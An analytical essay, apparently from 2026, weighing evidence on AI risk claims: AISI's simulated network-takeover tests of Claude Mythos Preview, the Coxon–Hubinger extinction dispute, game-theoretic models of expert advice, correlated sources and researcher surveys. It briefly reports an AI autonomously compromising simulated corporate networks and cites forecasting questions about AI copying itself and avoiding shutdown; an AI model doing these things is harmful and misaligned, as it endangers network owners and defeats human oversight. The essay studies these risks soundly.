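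Anthropic had given the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to the model, and AISI published its own results within about a week. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a "step up" in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level challenges that require breaking into a system to find hidden text. No model could solve any at that level before April 2025. AISI also tested it on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

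The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* points out that the simulated network had no active defenders and no security monitoring. Quinn made this the main point of *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, because AISI couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Willison, an independent software developer, read the same evaluation as support for Anthropic's claim that the model was exceptionally good at finding vulnerabilities. His reading goes a little too far, because AISI tested whether the model could carry out attacks in a simulation and didn't count flaws in real software.

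In May AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos, which took over the network in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, a gap of three or more successes would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower", a simulation that no model had solved before, is more convincing. It completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). It also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

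GPT-5.5 nevertheless provided the best argument that Anthropic had overstated its case. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and set out the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and its launch hadn't led to a catastrophe. AISI's figures also suggest a general advance. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, AISI had estimated in February that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both models substantially exceeded that trend.

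Some security practitioners were more concerned with the operational burden of using such a model. In *Mythos or mirage*, written for Airbus's security business, Jowers (2026) warned buyers to look past the marketing and consider that burden. The warning is fair for anyone thinking of buying the model for defence, but it has little bearing on how dangerous the model is when an attacker uses it.

| Part of the warning | Who could check it | Position by June 2026 |
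|---|---|---|
| Much better at attacks than earlier models | AISI | Confirmed in simulations |
| Able to take over a company's network | AISI | Narrowed to networks without active defenders |
| Far ahead of other developers' models | AISI and users of GPT-5.5 | Narrowed, since GPT-5.5 came close on many tests |
| Thousands of unknown flaws in major software | The software's makers, once told | Open, apart from the published examples |
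| Too dangerous for general release | Nobody directly | Open |

None of these replies refuted a result Anthropic had measured, but within about two months they corrected the impression that one company had a unique and unstoppable weapon. Anthropic had good reason to report its test results accurately, because it could expect AISI to publicly contradict inflated ones. It had much more freedom in describing what the results meant.

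The quiet launch of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence against the last claim in the table. If Project Glasswing's partners fixed the worst flaws in time, the warning would look exaggerated because people had acted on it. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July also bear on AISI's open question, but nobody has shown that the affected organisations were well defended.

### The dispute over extinction

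Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. His resignation started an argument that no institute could settle with a test. His thread, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces at length, made several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

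Coxon wrote that people in the AI companies "earnestly believe" that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior people say so in private but soften their language for the press. His former colleagues could have denied this, but they confirmed it. Evan Hubinger agreed and put the risk above 10% within a decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*.

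Coxon also claimed that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race, in which each company continues because it expects a less careful rival to overtake it if it stops. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon did not call the work fake. Hubinger went further than he needed to in support, writing that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. A company preparing to sell shares would hardly choose that message. An admission is stronger evidence when the speaker's own side would not have wanted it, just as a test that finds no danger is stronger evidence when it was run by someone who warns about AI risk.

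The claim that AI might kill everyone attracted attention, but Hubinger and Coxon both qualified it when pressed. Hubinger considers the risk from present models low and worries about systems that improve themselves. Coxon told CNN that there was currently no risk of extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He also told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. That prediction has a date, but people would have to agree on what "out of control" means to check it.

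Hubinger's 10% is much harder to test. Suppose an observer finds him and a sceptic who says 0.1% equally credible, and ten years pass safely. Hubinger gave this outcome a 90% chance and the sceptic gave it 99.9%, so the observer's confidence in Hubinger's view should fall only from 50% to about 47%. If the disaster happened, nobody would survive to update their view. Forecasts like these can therefore hardly damage the reputation of either a warner or a sceptic within a career.

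Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, accepts Coxon as a witness to thinking inside the companies but sees no reason to credit him with expertise about how the wider world works (*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, 2026). Marcus also says he has never seen a convincing explanation of how even a hostile superintelligence would kill every last human. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable", according to Prospect. In the same article, Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy, says that rules built around a future fantasy distract from governing the technology we have.

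In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) called the extinction claim completely unsubstantiated and argued that the breakdown of American regulators is a deadlier problem. Marcus and Bode are right that the argument has a gap, since Coxon did not explain in detail how extinction would happen. However, the lack of a convincing explanation is only modest evidence of safety when the danger is supposed to come from systems cleverer than the people trying to explain it.

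### When experts cannot prove anything

Economists call a claim *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the receiver can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a lone expert can still convey something this way, but only roughly. Suppose danger is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and a regulator wants its rules to be exactly as strict as the danger requires. A safety group knows the true figure but would like the rules to be 10 points stricter. If the regulator believed exact numbers, the group would always add 10. At best, the group can credibly say whether the danger is above or below 30, and the regulator sets the rules at the middle of that range, 65 or 15. If the danger is exactly 30, the group wants rules at 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It therefore prefers 15 when the danger is lower and 65 when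 it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert who also knows the truth and speaks after hearing the first. If both want stricter rules, the regulator does no better than by consulting only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions and neither is too extreme, hearing both helps, although the regulator can learn everything only if the first expert may reply to the second. In this model, Hubinger's support for Coxon adds nothing about extinction to what the more moderate of the two could have conveyed alone. An answer from Marcus is more useful, and Coxon's reply to Marcus might be more useful still.

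If opposed experts report at the same time, the regulator can learn the truth without a rebuttal. Suppose a developer also knows the danger and wants the rules 10 points laxer than the danger warrants. The regulator asks both for the number and follows it if they agree. Now suppose the group says 70 and the developer says 60. Splitting the difference at 65 would reward whichever of them lied. If the danger was 60, for example, the group's lie would have moved the rules 5 points towards the 70 it wants. To remove the incentive to lie, the regulator has to respond to this disagreement by setting a level of at least 80 or at most 50, which neither expert recommended. At 80, a group that lied gains nothing, because 80 is as far from its preferred 70 as 60 is. A developer that lied ends up worse off than if it had told the truth.

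This arrangement works only if the regulator never has to carry out the threat. Real experts make honest mistakes, so they will often disagree by a few points. A sensible regulator who hears 60 and 70 will conclude that the danger is about 65. Once the experts expect that, both have a reason to exaggerate, and the arrangement fails.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, made this criticism and proposed a more robust approach for decisions with more than one part. Suppose the regulator must decide how strict its release rules should be and how much public money to spend on safety research. The developer wants laxer rules but has no bias about the research budget, while a group of academics wants a larger budget but has no bias about the rules. The regulator can ask the developer about the budget and the academics about the rules. Neither can gain by lying,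 however strong its bias, because its answer affects only the part on which it agrees with the regulator. If an expert's bias covers both parts, the regulator can often find a combination of the two on which that expert has no bias.

The regulator can't do this if the experts' biases point in exactly opposite directions. Suppose the safety group wants everything stricter and the developer wants everything laxer in the same proportions. The regulator can then trust both of them only on the same side issue, not on the question that divides them. Exact opposition is therefore the worst case here, although it was the best case when senders could run tests. Problems also arise if the academics have only a rough idea of the danger and greater danger also calls for more research. The developer's answer about the research budget will then influence the regulator's view of the rules, so the developer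 has a reason to slant it.

Something like Battaglini's arrangement happened by accident in September. Marcus wants the public to give less weight to extinction, yet he vouched for Coxon's account of what the companies' staff believe. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, wrote that the warnings weren't just marketing and called the people behind them ideologues. So people with no wish to help the warners support the claim that they are sincere. Nobody is as neutral on whether the warnings are true. The models also assume that the experts know the answer, but no one knows whether AI will cause extinction.

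### Hype, regulatory capture and the reply

People who can't check a claim naturally ask why someone is making it. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers the charge that companies exaggerate AI's danger to advertise their products, draw attention away from present harms, or achieve *regulatory capture*. R Street, an American think tank, explains regulatory capture as industry steering regulation to its own advantage. For example, a government that believed AI was too dangerous for ordinary firms might allow only a few big companies to build it.

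The approaching stock market listings make the charge more plausible. The computer scientist Wendy Hall told the BBC that, because of the listings, some of the messages might be "PR and marketing". GZERO Media said that Anthropic and OpenAI are struggling to finance and build data centres, so a slower pace would suit them now. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* suggests that a pause might also give companies time to improve their profits before they sell shares.

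Alexander replies that the warnings came before the money. Dario Amodei took part in a long recorded conversation about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he feared an arms race and hoped competing organisations would cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI companies to OpenAI's executives. Hedley recalls that the company's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win. Alexander also points to academics with no company ties who are just as worried, and to employees who gave up valuable shares when they left. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI.

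These facts are strong evidence about motive, because a plan to inflate the value of shares in 2026 can't explain what Amodei said in 2013. But they don't rule out a mixed motive today, since a person can sincerely hold a belief that has since become profitable. Karpf expected Coxon to find another well-paid job in AI safety within a week, which, if true, makes Coxon's sacrifice smaller.

The same facts are much weaker evidence that the warnings are true, and the early dates count a little against them. No advanced AI model existed to observe in 2013. A person who has given the same warning ever since may be right, but the warning can't have depended much on what today's systems are like.

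Suspicion of hype can cancel most of a warning's effect, but it can't push a listener's belief in danger below where it started. Suppose the listener's prior probability of serious danger is 0.2. A candid insider would give a warning with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't, so the insider's warning raises the listener's probability to 0.5. A salesman would warn in either case, so his warning leaves it at 0.2. If the listener can't tell which of the two is speaking and considers both equally likely, the probability rises to about 0.27. It is therefore a mistake to infer safety from the fact that the speaker is selling something. It is also a mistake to infer danger from the speaker's sincerity, because a sincere ideologue who would warn in either case is no more informative than the salesman.

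Statements are more useful if they would have been different had the facts been different. In August, Anthropic still rated the risk from its models as low but wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because it saw early signs that AI was speeding up research. This was a small change in a routine report, and it could have gone the other way. A regulator can probably learn more from it than from a vivid warning by someone who has always been worried.

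How companies treat their own staff is also some evidence of their motives. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues that developers discourage employees from talking about extinction, which would make no sense if such talk were marketing. The most worried employees often resign before they speak, though Hubinger and Marks both still worked at Anthropic when they posted. Coxon's remark that executives soften their language in public supports Mowshowitz's argument and suggests that official statements may understate their fears.

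Alexander's other argument is that such a plot would be incredibly stupid. Kinzinger, a former congressman and a critic of the companies, lends this some support in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, where he blames much of the public anger at data centres on the industry's two years of frightening predictions. Investors, though, may hear the same predictions as a promise of enormous profits. Marcus believes they did, and that a decade of talk about doom made the leading companies richer and more powerful. But that is a claim about the effect of the warnings, and it would hold even if everyone who gave them was trying to stop the companies.

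The best way to judge the charge of capture is by the rules a company asks for and whether it keeps its own. A slower pace would restrain the leading developers first, which is odd if they want to shut out small competitors, but it would also protect their lead. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic removed its pledge to stop development if it couldn't control the risks, arguing that pausing alone would hand the industry to less cautious rivals. Karpf thinks such promises always end this way, and the episode does show that a voluntary pledge commits a developer to very little. Anthropic's reasoning fits a sincere fear of rivals and a wish to keep selling equally well, so the episode is weak evidence of its motive.

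People who play down AI risk also have motives. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups promoted the attacks on people who warn about AI, though he concedes that well-funded groups are also spreading the warnings. His evidence is a reason to discount the reassurances in the same way as the warnings, which leaves readers with their original view of the danger.

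### Opponents who agree on a test

Opponents can make their claims easier to check if they agree in advance on what would change their minds. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

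Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and shift their estimates, such as whether evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. By their own figures, one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. So even honest opponents who spent weeks on the problem found no near-term test that would settle their disagreement.

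The exercise removed some misunderstandings. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, broadly defined to include very low wellbeing, within the next thousand years. The worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was about how soon this might happen and how complete the disaster would be.

The institute later checked an earlier set of forecasts against events, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). In 2022 its expert forecasters had given an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its best general forecasters had given 2.3%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, which counts against confident predictions of slow progress. But forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear relation to their beliefs about extinction,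 so it couldn't be used to settle disagreements about that risk.

A more recent exchange involved two well-known documents from April 2025. *AI 2027*, whose authors include Kokotajlo and Alexander, is a scenario in which AI automates its own development and surpasses humans within a few years. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Members of both groups then published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until it became far more capable, and that it would stop being one if such systems arrived soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that governments should watch for a secret, rapid acceleration inside a company.

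That leaves a narrower dispute, mainly over when such systems will arrive and how fast they would spread. A regulator can act on the shared points without deciding who is right about 2027. However, the authors chose each other and both sides already wanted more transparency, so angrier opponents might have found less in common. Alexander's exchange with the psychologist Steven Pinker in October 2026 was much less friendly. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander agrees that live debates are bad for finding the truth, and explains that he had proposed one because he considered Pinker's writing on AI dishonourable. Still, he also holds Pinker to doubts about further progress dating back to 2019, and dated predictions are among the few things in this argument that readers can check.

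### Racing to warn and racing to rebut

Many of the worst mistakes in September were simple errors of fact. Marcus disagreed with Coxon, but complained that people were spreading false accounts of how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic, perhaps from an inaccurate AI-written profile. Others called Coxon an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. Bode attacked the idea that software would soon gain human-level awareness, but the posts in Hindustan Times warn of systems that can hack and acquire power, and predict nothing about awareness. The warnings were hasty too. Hubinger gave his 10% estimate in a short post without a calculation. When an interviewer asked Coxon how the end would come, he mentioned a new virus or an attack on infrastructure, an answer GZERO Media considered vague.

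Gentzkow and Kamenica's game between two news outlets helps to explain why rivals don't correct this haste. In the game, a thorough outlet usually loses readers to a fast rival. Each outlet cares about its share of an audience worth 4 points in total, and about how accurately the public is informed. Accuracy is 1 if both outlets are fast, 2 if one is thorough and 3 if both are. An outlet gets λ points for each unit of accuracy. The table shows one outlet's payoff.

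| | Rival is fast | Rival is thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet is fast | 2 + λ | 3 + 2λ |
| Outlet is thorough | 1 + 2λ | 2 + 3λ |

In both columns, the outlet loses 1 point of audience by being thorough and gains λ points for accuracy. It is therefore thorough only if λ is greater than 1, whatever its rival does. If λ is greater than 1 for only one of the two outlets, that outlet gets a quarter of the audience on average.

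The threshold rises with the value of the audience. If the whole audience is worth A points instead of 4, being thorough forfeits A/4 points, so λ has to exceed A/4. Coxon's thread drew tens of millions of views. In a week like that, a commentator who checks sources carefully in a quiet month may post within the hour, even though he cares about the truth just as much. This applies equally to those who want to amplify the warning and those who want to refute it.

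AISI is different because it doesn't depend on readers. When an institute's A is close to zero, even a slight concern for accuracy is enough to make it careful. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview were both careful and quick, since it already had the model and its simulations ready. There was no similar test to run for extinction, so commentators could respond quickly without anyone producing a better answer a week later.

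*The Newsroom Dilemma* (Pant and Trombetta, 2023) finds that more competition can improve reporting because it gives outlets more reason to build a reputation for accuracy, even though they also fear being second. This requires readers to find out eventually who was right. Claims that Mythos Preview was a marketing stunt, or a weapon that no network could withstand, could be checked against AISI's figures within weeks, but an estimate that the chance of extinction is 10%, or zero, will probably take much longer to check.

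## What if the senders share an interest or a source?

Companies that compete for the same customers may still want those customers to believe the same things. Competition brings out the facts on which their interests conflict, but perhaps not the rest. Even senders who have nothing to gain from each other's success may be repeating the same evidence.

### Which product is better, and whether either is any good

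Gentzkow and Kamenica illustrate the first problem with two firms that advertise by publishing test results. Either both products are bad, only firm 2's product is good, or both are good. A typical customer values a good product at 5, a bad one at −5 and buying neither at 0, though tastes vary somewhat. The table shows what customers do once they know the truth.

| What customers know | Buy from firm 1 | Buy from firm 2 | Buy neither |
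|---|---|---|---|
| Both are bad | 0.7% | 0.7% | 98.7% |
| Only firm 2's is good | Almost none | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Both are good | 49.8% | 49.8% | 0.3% |

The firms' interests conflict over whether firm 2's product is better. If firm 2's product is known to be good, firm 1 wants customers to think its own is just as good, while firm 2 would double its sales if customers knew it wasn't. In equilibrium, customers always find out whether firm 2's product is better, even when firm 1's product is certainly bad and firm 1 has only 0.7% of the market to protect. Such a small interest is enough because tests are free in the model. A real company wouldn't pay for an expensive study to protect so little.

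If the products are equally good or equally bad, both firms want customers to believe they are good. Suppose each possibility has a 50% chance. Out of 100 cases, both products are then bad in 50, and with the test that suits the firms best, customers discover this in only about 16. In the other 84 cases, customers put the chance that both products are good at 59%, and 83% of them buy. Overall, about 71% of customers buy something, compared with about 50% if they always knew the truth. Full revelation is also an equilibrium, but both firms prefer the equilibrium with this test.

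AI developers are in a similar position. Each wants its own model to be seen as safer than its rivals', and their public evidence often addresses that comparison. OpenAI and Anthropic compared each other's models in 2025, and Anthropic explained in 2026 how its break-ins differed from OpenAI's. But both want customers to believe that such models are safe enough to buy. The September 2026 calls for a slower pace are only a partial exception, because they concerned future development and not the models already on sale.

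Adding a sender who gains whenever a customer buys neither product solves the problem in the model. Every customer buys from firm 1, firm 2 or nobody, so one sender's gain is always a loss for the others. With the three senders' interests exactly opposed, full revelation is again the only equilibrium. In AI, this third sender might be a safety group, a company that sells simpler software, or a union whose members could lose their jobs. However, it would need to test both AI models thoroughly, and few such groups can.

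A government that backs its own country's developers is unlikely to take on this role. It has good reason to publish the faults of foreign models, as the US commerce department did with DeepSeek's, but it also wants its own industry to grow. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* reports that the Trump administration wants companies to regulate themselves and race ahead of China, and that it has eased federal permits for data centres. Such a government's interests are close to the developers' on whether to sell such models at all.

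Opposition politicians have more to gain from bad news about an industry the government supports. In June 2026 the Democratic congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed pausing construction of new data centres until laws protect the public from AI's dangers. After the Democrats won the midterm elections in November, Nvidia's shares fell 9.3% in a day. Investors evidently expected the result to matter, but a party's interests may change once it has to answer for economic growth.

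### When two senders on the same side are better

Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013) found that a receiver may learn most from two experts with the same extreme preference, which is an objection to all this. In the earlier example, the regulator estimated a model's safety score more accurately with a developer and a reseller than with a developer and a safety group.

In that example, each sender had its own 50% chance of having seen the score. Suppose instead that the reseller sees only what the developer passes on, so either both have seen the score or neither has. They then hide every score below 41, as a lone developer would, instead of every score below 33. The regulator's average squared error, which was 11% smaller than with the developer and the safety group, is now about 37% larger. It stops being smaller once the correlation between whether one sender has seen the score and whether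 the other has exceeds about 0.2.

The regulator also has to be suspicious enough of silence. If it keeps assuming a score of 50 whenever it hears nothing, its error is about 25% larger with the like-minded pair than with the opposed pair, even if the senders' chances of seeing the score are independent. Two reassurers can therefore be better than a reassurer and a warner, but only if they have separate evidence and their audience knows how to interpret silence.

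### How many independent sources are there?

Statisticians have a simple way of counting sources that overlap. Suppose n people estimate the same quantity, their errors have the same variance, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n. With correlated errors, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n times that of one estimate. The effective number of independent sources is therefore

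n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r).

Ten warners whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 count as about 1.8 independent ones.

| Number of sources | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If sources have a correlation of r with one another, they are equivalent to at most 1 ÷ r independent sources, no matter how many there are. At a correlation of 0.5, going from ten people warning to a hundred adds the equivalent of less than a fifth of an independent source, far less than one person with separate evidence would add.

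People who share evidence, assumptions or interests can make correlated errors. Nobody can measure the correlation for a question like extinction, since the right answer is unknown. Judging accuracy by how closely the sources agree is also a mistake, because errors they all share don't show up as disagreement.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered a question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts give. According to the paper, these aren't independent judgments. The models probably repeat what was in their training data, which includes published surveys of experts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the 241 models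 count as only 1.1 independent sources.

### Three estimates from one set of measurements

People cite one trend more than any other as evidence that AI is advancing quickly. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled human. Several organisations agree that time horizons have recently doubled about every four months:

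- AISI put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).
- Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, put it at 4 to 4.5 months in their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*.
- Anthropic put it at roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

AISI, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic all depend on METR. AISI's figure is for the growth over time of METR's horizon at an 80% success rate, rather than 50%. The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on METR's series and its own judgment about the trend. Anthropic quotes METR's measurements of its Claude models. Each organisation may have done its own analysis carefully, but if METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all three are wrong in the same direction.

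In March 2026 METR corrected its statistical model, which lowered the horizons of some recent models by up to 20%. If horizons had seemed to grow eightfold in a year, doubling every 4 months, cutting the latest value by 20% would lengthen the doubling time to about 4.5 months for everyone who used the series. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview has already reached that level. Estimates that use the series therefore share this weakness when they cover the newest models.

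In February, AISI used its own hacking tasks to estimate that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. That is a second source, though many of the models were the same and AISI also measured tasks by how long they take humans. The four-month figure should probably count as slightly more than one independent estimate, but far fewer than four.

Forecasters aren't fully separate from evaluators either. METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot survey that asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in prediction) what they would expect to follow from various hypothetical test results. Their answers can help people interpret an evaluation, but can't confirm that it measured the right thing.

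### Counting the same evidence twice

Many people don't correct for overlapping sources even when they have all the information they need. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants to estimate an unknown number from the signals of four computers. The signals were independent and right on average. Some participants saw all four directly. Others saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each the average of that signal and one of the other three.

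Suppose the first computer's signal is 130 and the other three are 100. The best estimate is the average of the four signals, 107.5. But a participant given the reports sees 130 and three values of 115. Averaging these gives 118.75, because the first signal now counts for 62.5% of the estimate instead of 25%. Participants knew how the reports were made and could have worked out the original signals. Some did, but many treated the reports as independent, so their estimates moved too far towards the shared signal.

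Most participants had the mathematical skills to get the right answer. They did much better when the experimenters drew their attention to the correlation and the signals behind the reports. Readers of AISI, the AI Futures Project and Anthropic have a harder task, because none of the three publishes a simple average of METR's result and its own.

A sender can exploit this mistake. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) prove in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* that a sender with enough correlated signals can lead such a receiver to almost any belief, whatever the truth. In the regulator's case, where the prior is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, a lone safety group could get at most 60 of every 100 systems restricted. Now suppose the group has several organisations report the result of the same test, and the regulator thinks each report comes from a separate test.

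| Reports of one test | False alarms among safe systems | Systems restricted per 100 | True chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 60 | 50% |
| 2 | 65% | 76 | 40% |
| 10 | 92% | 94 | 32% |

When there are ten reports, each alarm alone gives the regulator almost no information, but ten alarms together convince it. A developer could also convince the regulator with ten announcements of one flattering result. An opponent could counter either set of reports without running a test, by showing that they have a common source.

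### Do the warners form one community?

Karpf makes this kind of argument about the people who warn of extinction. He points out that practically everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to improving human reasoning. He says its members depend on the community for their careers, fortunes and even romances, and have talked one another into the same extreme conclusions. If he is right, a dozen resignations and open letters may be little more evidence than a single one.

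The history of the best-known people warning about AI risk partly supports him. Alexander recounts that Amodei's 2013 conversation about superintelligence included Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings did much to start the Rationalist movement. In 2017 OpenAI's safety team consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano. Christiano later founded a safety nonprofit and estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after human-level AI. Alexander himself is one of the Rationalist community's most popular writers.

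How people come to speak publicly can add to the overlap. In the autumn of 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that warns about AI, released interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading developers. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

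These insiders give different estimates, however. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told Palisade that the chance of extinction was at least 10%, while Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared it to a coin toss. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. They may all err in the same direction, but they haven't simply copied one another's estimates.

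The best evidence against Karpf is a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in December 2024 the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. They received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing those from people they had invited by mistake.

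The researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". On the general version of the question, the median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. So about 760 published researchers, mostly academics according to Alexander, put the risk at 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all belong to one social circle.

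They also disagree far more than the AI models did. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. This spread is a good reason not to treat 10% as an expert consensus, but it also counts against the idea that researchers have absorbed a single community's belief.

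The low response rate is the survey's main weakness. The 760 or so worried researchers make up about 4% of those invited, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to reply. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked for this bias in the previous survey, which had 2,778 participants. Such a check can compare the response rates of known groups, but it can't show how worried those who didn't reply were. AI Impacts also has long-standing ties to the community that Karpf describes, which matters more for the choice of questions than for the answers.

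Wording had a large effect elsewhere in the survey. Researchers gave 2042 as the year when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When the question was about automating every occupation, the year was 2098. If two similar questions can produce answers 56 years apart, a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment is a very rough figure.

The survey doesn't confirm Hubinger's estimate either, although the figure 10% appears in both. His estimate was for human extinction within a decade, while the question the researchers answered had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. A person could answer 10% to that question and much less than 1% to Hubinger's.

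Most researchers also don't share the warners' priorities. When asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. While 83% were seriously concerned about false information, only 46% were as concerned about a powerful AI with the wrong goals. Portfolio also describes a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of 103 researchers surveyed in October 2026 wanted the most advanced development slowed, but most saw the greatest dangers in how people use AI.

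Smaller expert surveys need similar care, because their answers may not be independent. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a survey of 50 Nordic researchers and other experts. The highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university, who may have discussed the question for years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts usually see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changed. The method can correct individual mistakes, but it makes the final answers less independent than the first ones.

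Karpf is therefore probably right about many of the most prominent warners, and a reader should count their statements as a few sources instead of dozens. He is wrong if he means that serious concern exists only in their community. Still, the survey shows only how widely researchers hold a belief. They may not have reached it from separate evidence, since many of them have presumably read the same arguments.

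### Who pays the warners and their opponents?

A few donors have provided much of the money for AI safety groups. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, is another major donor. Moskovitz and Tallinn also invested in Anthropic in 2021. Groups that depend on the same donors have a reason to choose similar topics and avoid similar criticisms, even if nobody tells them to. But an investment in Anthropic would lose value if governments stopped the industry, so it can't explain why some of these groups want governments to stop it.

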